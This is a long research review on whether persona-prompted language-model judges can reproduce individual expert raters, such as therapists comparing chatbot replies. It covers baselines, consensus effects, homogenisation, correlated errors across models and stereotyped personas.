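Twins built from interviews also need to be compared with a baseline. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans matched those people's answers on a general social survey 0.83 times as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the score to 0.86, while a description of each person's demographics alone scored 0.74. On economic games, the twins scored only 0.66.

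Agreement is more informative when expressed as a share of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. On the first of the therapist's tasks, the persona covers (80 − 50)/(84 − 50), or 88%, of that distance. On the second, the share is negative. A poor-looking result can also seem more respectable when compared with the ceiling. Fine-tuning matched only a third of the scores that Lin and colleagues' experts gave to business proposals, but those experts repeated only 37.5% of their own scores three months later.

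The test cases also have to be new to the model. Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly reproduced the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment that had probably appeared in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed version. The company's therapists have never published their judgements of chatbot replies, so its main risk is instead that the assistant's replies will change during training, and a persona that does well on the current replies may do worse on later ones. The company could check this by testing each persona on replies from a model that wrote none of the persona's examples.

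### Dietitians, psychologists and medical summaries

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment most like the company's. The researchers recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and gave each group 25 prompts from its own field. For each prompt, the experts chose the better of two replies, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo, and explained why. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, first without a persona and then with an instruction to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. Ten lay people per field also compared the replies.

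| Agreement on the better reply | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, no persona | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and experts, professional persona | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people, no persona | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and lay people, professional persona | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people considerably more often than with experts. The persona moved it towards the experts and away from the lay people, but only by four percentage points, or one prompt out of 25. All of GPT-4's figures are multiples of four, which suggests that Szymanski and colleagues compared it with a single verdict per prompt, and that the persona made it agree with the experts on a net one more prompt in each field. Another useful baseline would be a rule that always chose GPT-4o's reply over the older model's.

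The experts also answered narrower questions, such as which reply was clearer. With the persona, GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists on clarity fell from 70% to 40%. Judging by the written explanations, this may be because the psychologists wanted short replies in simple language that would not overwhelm a client, while GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed reply as clearer. Each figure for these narrower questions is based on only about ten comparisons, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

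In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025) tested whether GPT-4 would agree more with experts if its prompt included a few of their judgements. Four people with master's degrees or doctorates in biomedical fields compared summaries of medical research, and could answer that two summaries were about the same. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 then answered the same questions, with either no examples or eight of the experts' judgements in the prompt.

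| Kappa | Overall preference | Which is more complex | Which is more relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.38 | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 and experts, no examples | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 and experts, eight examples | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

The experts' agreement with each other was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which covers several raters at once, and GPT-4's agreement with them was measured with Cohen's kappa, so the figures don't establish that GPT-4 agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other. It is clearer that the examples didn't help, and that they made agreement on complexity worse. Hsu and colleagues took two examples from each of the four experts, so the prompt mixed the experts' tastes instead of giving GPT-4 one person to imitate.

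### Matching the consensus is not matching a person

More recent medical studies have far more data and address the narrower question of whether a reply meets a written criterion. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese physicians each answered the same 82,500 questions of this kind about replies from 11 language models. One group had 90 members, mostly doctors still in specialist training, and the other had 45, mostly more senior. Agreement between the two groups averaged a macro-F1 of 0.772.

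GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against the first group and 0.738 against the second. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly better, at 0.782 and 0.771. After fine-tuning on 52,209 physician decisions about replies from 12 other models, its scores rose to 0.844 and 0.808, higher than the physicians' agreement with each other. The test replies came from models absent from its training data, so the gain was not limited to writing styles it had already seen.

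*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with newer models. Pairs of Japanese physicians checked replies to health questions and agreed on 75.6% of 911 decisions, with a kappa of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.756. A further physician-led review settled the disagreements. Nine model configurations scored between 0.795 (GPT-6.1-Sol) and 0.851 (Qwen3.8-27B) against the resulting labels, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.850.

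So all of those models agreed with the final labels better than the physicians agreed with each other, but this standard is much easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the company's two therapists disagree on 25 of every 100 pairs, and an LLM judge with no persona gives one answer to each pair. The judge can match both therapists on the 75 pairs where they agree, and it must match exactly one of them on the other 25. Its average agreement with the two can therefore reach 75 + 12.5 = 87.5%, even though they agree with each other only 75% of the time and the judge has no information about either.

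The Japanese data fit this calculation almost exactly. The final labels agreed with the two physicians 85.8% and 89.8% of the time, an average of 87.8%, and the formula gives 100 − 24.4/2, or 87.8%. None of the nine models reached 85.8%, but the physicians had an advantage because their own decisions helped determine the final labels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. Three chief physicians judged each reply, and the researchers scored each physician against a label based on the other two's judgments, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed.

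Scores were lower when the target was an individual physician's label instead of a consensus. Hisada and colleagues also ran their graders on 52 cases from HealthBench, an earlier benchmark published with individual physicians' decisions. The graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against those physicians, who agreed with one another at 0.728. The cases and the language also differed, so the change of target may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model can match a consensus better than a typical physician does and match individual physicians less well than they match one another.

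To find out whether a persona captures one therapist's judgment, the company has to check the pairs on which she disagrees with most of her colleagues. Suppose there are 20 such pairs out of 100. A persona that always predicts the majority's choice matches her on the other 80 and on none of the 20. Another persona might match her on 68 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. Both have a fidelity of 80%, but only the second captures anything specific to her. PersonaJudge barely beat chance on pairs of this kind.

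With only two therapists there is no majority, but the company can test the personas on pairs where the therapists disagree. A judge that gives the same answer for both therapists will match exactly one of them on each of those pairs, so its fidelity averages 50% across the two, however good its judgement. The two personas must average more than 50% to show that they capture differences between the therapists. If both therapists judged the same 100 pairs and disagreed on 25, each persona's score on those 25 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The company would need several hundred shared pairs for a useful answer. It should also ask the therapists to judge the disputed pairs again, because some of the disagreements will be slips that no persona could predict.

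### Individuals who are not experts

None of these health studies simulates an individual clinician. Szymanski and colleagues gave their persona a profession, Hsu and colleagues mixed examples from four people, and Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on the pooled decisions of many doctors. Lin and colleagues simulated individual professionals, but only nine, and none in health care. PersonaJudge modelled trained annotators. Larger studies of how closely personas match individuals use students and members of the public.

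*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 321 first-year high-school students in Japan. The students answered biology questions, received AI-written feedback and rated it from one to three on six criteria, such as how easy it was to understand. GPT-5 had no information about the students but predicted their average ratings fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.638, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

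Individual students' ratings were much harder to predict. Without examples of a student's own ratings, many of the six models reached a correlation of only about 0.1. Six examples from the same student raised the correlation in every case, up to 0.479 for Gemini 3.5 Flash when the prompt also included the student's answers to a personality questionnaire. This is more encouraging than the result for medical summaries, where the examples came from several people. For the group as a whole, the same examples brought the larger models' predicted averages closer to the students' real averages, but often did not improve how the models ranked them and sometimes made the ranking worse.

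The gain may also be smaller than it looks for a company that needs preference pairs. Furuhashi and colleagues calculated the correlation across all students' ratings, so a model could improve partly by learning which students rate generously. But a generous student gives both replies higher scores, so knowing that she is generous doesn't help predict which one she prefers.

### Right on average, wrong about the person

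Digital twins show most clearly how a simulation can match a group's average answers without matching those of its individual members. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12 classic experiments from Twin-2K-500, using the twins that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. One was a framing experiment, in which describing the same choice differently changes people's answers. The change in wording shifted the average answer by 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins, so the twins reproduced the effect but somewhat exaggerated it.

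Wang and colleagues then tested whether the twins' answers reflected differences between individuals. They subtracted the average answer for each wording from every person's answer and did the same for the twins. The correlation between the remainders was 0.003. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among people who had read the same wording would not have changed the average effect. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong, so accuracy about individual differences doesn't guarantee accuracy about average effects, or vice versa.

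Peng and colleagues ran a broader test with GPT-4.1, giving each twin its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They invited the same respondents back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, and compared each person's answers with the twin's.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
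| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Full personas, built from the 500 answers, were barely more accurate than personas built from 14 demographic facts, but their predictions correlated noticeably better with people's actual answers. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their feeling of having little control as 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic personas predict 3 for both, while full personas predict 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the full personas put the two people in the right order. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, and the best correlation from any configuration was 0.232.

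Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found much the same with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Average accuracy over 17 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations with individual people's answers were below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than random matching. Correlations were much higher when Zhang and Ma compared one person's answers to several questions with the twin's answers to the same questions. That comparison is easier because a model can do well by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with.

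The company could make the same mistake. If most therapists prefer reply A to the list of sleep tips, a persona that predicts A is marked correct whether or not it reflects this particular therapist. An expert may judge more consistently within her own field than the twins' subjects, who were ordinary Americans answering questions about attitudes and behaviour. But those subjects had supplied far more information about themselves than 100 preference pairs would provide, and their twins still distinguished them from one another only weakly.

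### What makes an expert easier to simulate

The best-supported predictor of a persona's agreement with an expert is how close the expert's views already are to the model's default. The clearest evidence is that GPT-4 agreed with lay people on 80% of health prompts and with experts on 60 to 64%. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no persona (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

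One such default is a preference for thorough responses. GPT-5's average rating of feedback differed from the students' by at least one point in 65 combinations of feedback and criterion, and it was higher in all 65. Twenty-nine of these involved feedback designed to cover everything the student needed. GPT-4 also favoured detail when psychologists wanted brevity. A therapist who likes short replies will therefore probably be harder to simulate than one who likes full explanations. A persona of the first therapist would also be more useful, because an ordinary LLM judge would already agree with the second.

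Models can also be stricter than experts. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 judged that replies met 37% of the criteria, while the two groups of physicians judged that they met 51% and 54%. All nine of Hisada and colleagues' configurations were also too strict. Strictness matters less for preference pairs, because a judge that marks both replies down equally can still choose the right one.

A second likely predictor of agreement is whether the expert's criteria are visible in the text. GPT-4 agreed with Hsu and colleagues' experts far more on which summary was more complex than on which was more relevant. But the experts also agreed with one another more on complexity, so the low figure for relevance may reflect disagreement among the experts more than a failure of simulation. Szymanski and colleagues' experts often objected to problems that a reader would need training to notice, such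 as missing information or a diagnosis suggested from a couple of vague symptoms, and GPT-4 frequently overlooked these. However, its agreement with the psychologists was much higher on accuracy (80%) than on clarity, which doesn't fit a simple rule that visible qualities are easier.

Decisive raters should be easier to simulate too, though the evidence for this is indirect. If a rater often has no real preference, or changes her mind when she sees the same pair again, the model has less to learn from her and can't match her judgements as closely. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians disagreed most about replies that were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This shows that some cases are harder to settle, but not that some physicians are harder to predict. Before deciding whose judgement to simulate, the company could run a small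 test of how decisive and consistent each therapist is, by having them judge 50 pairs twice with the option of choosing neither reply.

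## Why do simulated raters agree with one another too much?

Suppose again that the company's two therapists disagree on 25 of every 100 pairs. Faithful personas should disagree about as often, but personas usually differ from one another less than the people they stand for do. This homogenisation takes several forms. Personas of different people may give nearly the same answers. They may avoid extreme ratings, which matters more for scores than for preference pairs. Personas that run on one model may make the same mistakes on the same cases. If the company simulated twenty therapists and took a majority vote, shared mistakes could leave it with little more information than one vote would give.

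### Two experts played by four models

In an appendix to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe building personas of two real experts who study tutoring, each based on that expert's PhD thesis. The experts had each independently labelled 825 things that tutors said in 14 sessions, using categories such as giving a hint or praising the student's process. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each case.

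GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled all 825 utterances three times, once as expert A, once as expert B and once with no persona. The researchers then measured how well the sets of labels agreed with one another.

| Sets of labels compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model, with different personas or none | about 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Different models, with the same expert's persona | about 0.48 to 0.64 |

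Changing the model therefore altered the labels more than changing the expert did. The real experts had initially disagreed on 336 utterances, or 41%. GPT-4o's versions of them disagreed on 110, or 13%, so the simulated experts must have agreed on at least 226 of the utterances the real experts had disagreed on.

The researchers also tried to simulate the experts' discussions. Two copies of GPT-4o, one for each expert, debated a disputed utterance for up to ten rounds. When the copies started from the real experts' labels on the 336 disputed utterances, they reached the experts' consensus 47.6% of the time with the personas and 52.1% without them. Excluding unresolved debates, which these figures count as failures, raises the rates to 53% and 59%. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, a coin toss would have matched them half the time, so the debates recovered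 little of what the experts had learned from each other.

The copies did no better when they started from their own labels. Before debating, GPT-4o matched the consensus on 40.2% of utterances with one persona and 41.3% with the other. After the copies debated their 110 disagreements, the combined result was 41.3%.

Personas built from the experts' own labels, instead of their academic writing, might have differed more. Still, the experiment suggests that a company that gives one model two therapists' names may not get two separate opinions. He, Zhou and colleagues drew the same lesson, and used models from several developers in their main experiment, which was on revising labelling instructions.

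### How much of the spread goes missing

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, found a similar pattern in preferences between chatbot answers. They collected eight good answers to each prompt, so that people could reasonably differ over which was best. They then gave one reward model 1,000 short persona descriptions and had it choose each persona's favourite answer. As an alternative, they simulated 1,000 users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions.

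One answer won a majority of the votes on about 90% of prompts with the persona descriptions, compared with about half of prompts with the mixtures. At least five of the eight answers received a vote on roughly 30% of prompts with personas and 60% with mixtures. By several measures, the personas' preferences were about half as diverse as the mixtures'. The researchers chose how varied to make the mixtures, so they are not a benchmark for how much humans disagree. Still, ten models produced more variety than a thousand descriptions given to one model, which is consistent with the result for the tutoring experts.

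In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 500 digital twins from Twin-2K-500, run on GPT-4, rate ten statements about distrust of the health-care system. They compared the ratings with those of 400 jurors in Philadelphia from an earlier study. The twins' ratings varied less on every statement, with an average standard deviation of about 0.60 on a five-point scale, against 1.14 for the jurors. On "My medical records are kept private", the figures were 0.32 and 1.18.

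The twins and the jurors represent different people, and the people the twins were modelled on had more education, so some of the gap may be real. These differences are unlikely to account for half the spread. Peng and colleagues, who compared twins with the people they were modelled on, also put insufficient individuation first among five distortions they identified.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the twins avoid extreme answers, and overall the twins did choose them less often. But when asked whether they receive high-quality medical care, the twins had an average distrust score of 1.42, where 1 is the lowest possible. At least 58% of them must have chosen the most extreme option to produce that average. It seems more accurate to say that the twins mostly choose the same answer, usually a moderate one.

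More detailed personas can also give answers that are too similar. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 1,144 people with 26 attributes each, from age and country to hobbies and physical appearance, and had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. Seven of the models used a narrower range of answers than a sample of 2,058 real people did. The worst, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for role-play, answered "3" on the five-point scale 83.7% of the time. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped. But the problem depends on the task. The same role-play model gave the most varied answers of any model when judging moral dilemmas. The study also did not test the largest commercial models.

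For a counselling company, the most relevant evidence may be about how models give advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to sort replies to 1,280 personal problems posted on Reddit into five approaches, including supportive reassurance, constructive challenge and neutral practical help. They call the approach of a single reply a "persona"; the word doesn't refer to a simulated person. Supportive reassurance made up 46% of the human replies but between 91% and 99.8% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Using other AI judges changed the size of the gap but not its direction. The experiment tested how models write advice, not how they rate it. If the same tendency affects their ratings, a model simulating a therapist who often challenges her clients may still favour the reassuring reply.

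### Why twenty personas may count as one or two

A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Suppose a panel has n raters, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of raters, n_eff, is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally noisy. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

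n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an error correlation of 0.6, five personas count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent raters, and twenty count as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding more personas can never raise the number above 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

| Error correlation | Five personas count as | Twenty personas count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
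| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The tutoring experiment's published percentages imply that its two GPT-4o personas both matched the consensus on 317 utterances, both missed it on 469, and disagreed on the remaining 39, where only one matched it. Their errors therefore have a correlation of about 0.90, which makes the two personas equivalent to about 1.05 independent raters. This is only one pair of personas, and some of the shared errors may come from unclear labelling instructions, which would mislead any rater. But the result suggests that an error correlation of 0.6 may be too low an estimate for personas that share a model.

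Using several models reduces this agreement only partly. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added less than a new family of models. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent raters.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, without personas, on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.2 independent raters. On a set of preference pairs, they counted as 2.0. Kohli estimates that panels of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent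 judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Stronger models do not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average error correlation between models from three leading companies at 0.77, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters.

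*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same thing for newer models judging preference pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the correct answer 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent raters. Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent raters from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding less accurate judges can therefore make a panel more independent but its labels worse.

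Mistakes in the reference labels may explain part of the correlation between very accurate judges. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the case right is marked wrong, so the judges seem to err together. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 4% of cases. Each judge would score about 92%, and their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random hardly affected their result, but they tested this on a panel of weaker judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

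### Which explanations have been tested

The best-tested explanation is post-training, the stages that turn a model trained only to predict text into an assistant. Developers usually train the model first to imitate example answers and then on preferences. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two versions of one Qwen model, each of which answered the same questions ten times. The version without post-training gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers per question, and the assistant gave 3.6.

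The evidence points more to imitation training than to preference training, which often gets the blame because it rewards a model for one generally popular way of answering. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) follows a 70-billion-parameter Llama model through post-training, using questions from the World Values Survey. At the start, the spread of the model's simulated answers was 1.22 times that of real people's answers. Imitation training reduced this ratio by 0.63, and preference training raised it by 0.05. Kumar and colleagues found much the same in a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B. Its share of reassuring replies rose from 27% to 70% after imitation training and to 78% after preference training, then ended at 74%. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges with reinforcement learning, the correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

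*SimBench* (2025) compared 13 pairs of models with and without post-training. Post-training made the models much better at predicting human answers on questions where people mostly agree, but worse where opinion was most divided. The company might therefore get reasonable labels on clear cases but lose the differences between its therapists on the rest.

A second cause is that each persona tends to give the most likely answer. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of therapists would choose reply A, and the company asks it to judge as 100 therapists in turn. If nothing in their descriptions changes the estimate, the model may choose A all 100 times. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compares prompting characters separately with asking the model to describe the whole population at once. The pooled choices of the separately prompted characters collapsed onto one option in 85% of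 cases, even though the same model could describe a wider spread when asked about the whole population. The 85% figure does not compare the simulated choices with those of real people. The collapse was most severe where one answer looked right or proper. Clinical questions often have such an answer, so simulated therapists may be especially prone to this problem.

Thin persona descriptions are a more doubtful explanation. Background attributes usually explained less than 10% of the variation between human raters in earlier work cited in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), but adding more of them doesn't seem to help. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. In one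 large Qwen model, the average distance between the model's internal representations of different personas fell from 14.4 for the simplest personas to 5.9 for the richest.

The distance between personas inside a model may not match the difference in their judgements, but the paper's other tests point to the same conclusion. In a marketing task, personas given only an age and gender predicted behaviour with 62% accuracy, while those given detailed customer profiles were 51 to 53% accurate. A therapist's own past judgements might still separate her persona from a colleague's, because the details added in these tests were general attributes, and examples of a person's own choices have worked better in other studies.

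Shared training data is a plausible explanation, but the least tested. Developers rely on much of the same public text, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the correlation in that study, and adjusting for it hardly changed Hossain and colleagues' main figure for leading models. Something else makes the models alike, and shared data is an obvious candidate, but none of these studies tested it by training otherwise identical models on separate data.

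### Is the added variety the experts' variety?

Personas do make a model's judgements more varied. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) had two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, label 571 social-media posts as toxic or not. Each model labelled the posts once with each of 1,000 personas and 1,000 times without a persona. Agreement with the human majority varied far more between personas than between repeated runs without one. When the researchers reran selected personas 30 times each, the personas' ranking on this measure stayed almost exactly the same.

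This is compatible with the tutoring experiment. Fröhling and colleagues compared answers given with and without personas, while He, Zhou and colleagues could compare persona answers with the experts' answers. A persona may change a model's answers, but by less than replacing one person with another would. The size of the change may also depend on the model. *SLMJury* (2026) found that a "lenient" persona lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points but hardly affected two stronger judges, Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B. Those tests had correct answers, so strong models may respond more to personas on matters of taste.

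The variety in the toxicity labels may also not have reflected real differences between people. With Mistral, the personas closest to the human majority tended to be appreciative or to seek and offer advice. With Qwen, they tended to be critical or sceptical, and the advice-givers matched the majority less well. If the personas reproduced how such people judge, the same kinds should have been closest to the majority with both models. Combining up to 100 personas in a vote didn't bring the labels closer to the human majority either. Adding a word about race or politics to a persona changed the average rating very little.

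A model's answers can also become more varied without becoming more like people's. One model in Xiao and colleagues' personality test used a wider range of answers than people did, but its combinations of answers were mostly unlike any real person's. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate human advice, and its replies became as varied as the human ones, but much of the new variety came from cynical replies where a person had offered constructive challenge. Experienced advice-givers ranked the imitation models above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

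The company also shouldn't try to reproduce all the variation between its therapists. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, separates systematic differences, such as stable personal standards, from random ones, such as lapses of attention. It cites a study in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If half of the therapists' disagreements are slips, it may be appropriate for the personas to disagree less often than the therapists do.

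A matching rate of disagreement doesn't show that the personas are faithful either. The company could make them disagree on 25 of every 100 pairs by adding random noise. But if the therapists also disagree on 25, only about six pairs would divide both groups, and on half of those the personas would take the wrong sides. Testing the personas on the pairs that divide the therapists would reveal these errors. He, Zhou and colleagues could have run this check, because they kept both experts' original labels, but they scored the personas only against the consensus.

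## When does a persona judge by stereotype?

Personas can disagree with one another as often as real experts do and still misrepresent them. Suppose one of the company's therapists trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which often sets exercises between sessions, and the other in psychodynamic therapy, which pays more attention to a client's past. Both prefer reply A because it includes a question about self-harm. A model given only each therapist's type of training might make the CBT persona favour any reply with an exercise and the psychodynamic persona favour any reply that mentions childhood. The personas would then disagree more than the therapists do. Stereotyping like this replaces real differences between people with commonly assumed ones, whereas homogenisation just removes the real differences. A model can do both at once, for example by making psychodynamic therapists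 unlike everyone else but identical to one another.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a simulation a caricature if it shows both individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that a classifier can tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person", so a persona whose answers are indistinguishable from that default can't be a caricature. Exaggeration means that the answers focus on the persona's defining traits instead of the topic. When GPT-4 discussed computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, for example, it wrote mainly about identity. The paper measures exaggeration on a scale where 0 is how the model writes about the topic as an unspecified person and 1 is how it writes as the persona when given no topic.

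GPT-4's simulations were most prone to caricature for political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. But the measure of caricature doesn't compare the answers with those of real members of the group, so it can show that the answers focus on identity but not whether real people's answers would too.

### Why models may describe groups from the outside

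People rarely state their race, gender or disability when they write online, and text that mentions a group is often about its members rather than by them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model asked to answer as a member of a group therefore tends to reproduce what outsiders think of that group, which they call misportrayal. They also argue that models flatten groups, portraying members as more alike than they are, because training rewards predicting likely text.

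Wang and colleagues tested both claims with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imagined how a member would answer. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions 100 times as a member of each group. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to see whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or the imagined ones.

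| Comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to outsiders | Life as a member of the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Nonbinary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |

One GPT-4 answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began with a statement that the speaker couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

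The researchers found no misportrayal when the models judged whether a message was toxic or reworded a text positively, because the personas hardly changed the models' answers. These tasks are the most similar to comparing counselling replies, so the experiment gives less reason to worry about simulated raters than about simulated interviewees. But all four models date from 2023, and later work with many more models has found that personas do shift ratings.

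Flattening appeared almost everywhere. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three in 100 answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, turned GPT-4's text into nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

The explanation for misportrayal is more convincing than the one for flattening. The usual training penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. If 70% of writers hold a view, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has a penalty of 1.39. Training a model to predict text therefore doesn't by itself reward narrow answers, which fits the finding that one Llama model's answers were more varied than real people's until post-training narrowed them. Misportrayal can still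 occur, because a model that matched its data perfectly would reproduce outsiders' descriptions if those made up most of the data.

Wang and colleagues didn't test professions, where the balance between text written by a group and text written about it may be better. Therapists publish textbooks, case studies and training materials under their professional titles, so training data probably includes plenty of text that therapists wrote as therapists. But it also includes descriptions of therapists in novels, film scripts and clients' reviews, and few therapists have published comparisons of chatbot replies. A model could have learned what therapists write about theory and still rely on their popular image when choosing between two replies.

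### Do newer models still use the same stereotypes?

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe themselves as people of 15 combinations of race and gender, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They picked out the words significantly more common in a group's descriptions than in those of white people or men, whom English-language text tends to treat as the default. A classifier could identify the group behind a GPT-4 description 96% of the time, even without explicit references to race or gender. The personas were this easy to tell apart partly because of stereotypes. The models' descriptions used more words from a published list of racial stereotypes than descriptions real people had written from the same prompts. These words were mostly flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic" for a Black man, which makes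 the stereotyping easy to miss.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, and still found stereotypes. Black personas spoke of resilience and strength, Middle Eastern personas spoke of faith, and personas from every non-white group spoke of their heritage or culture. Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worst, and the smallest, OLMo 2 7B, did best.

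Stereotyping depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When prompts explicitly asked OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in a language other than English. When the prompt instead gave the same facts as answers in an interview, none were. Using a surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", also reduced the number of stereotyped words. In the best model, the interview format brought survey answers slightly closer to those of the real group, but surnames didn't. A surname may simply reduce the group's influence on the model's output, without adding any information about the group's opinions. The company could try the interview format for a therapist's background, although Lutz and colleagues didn't test professions.

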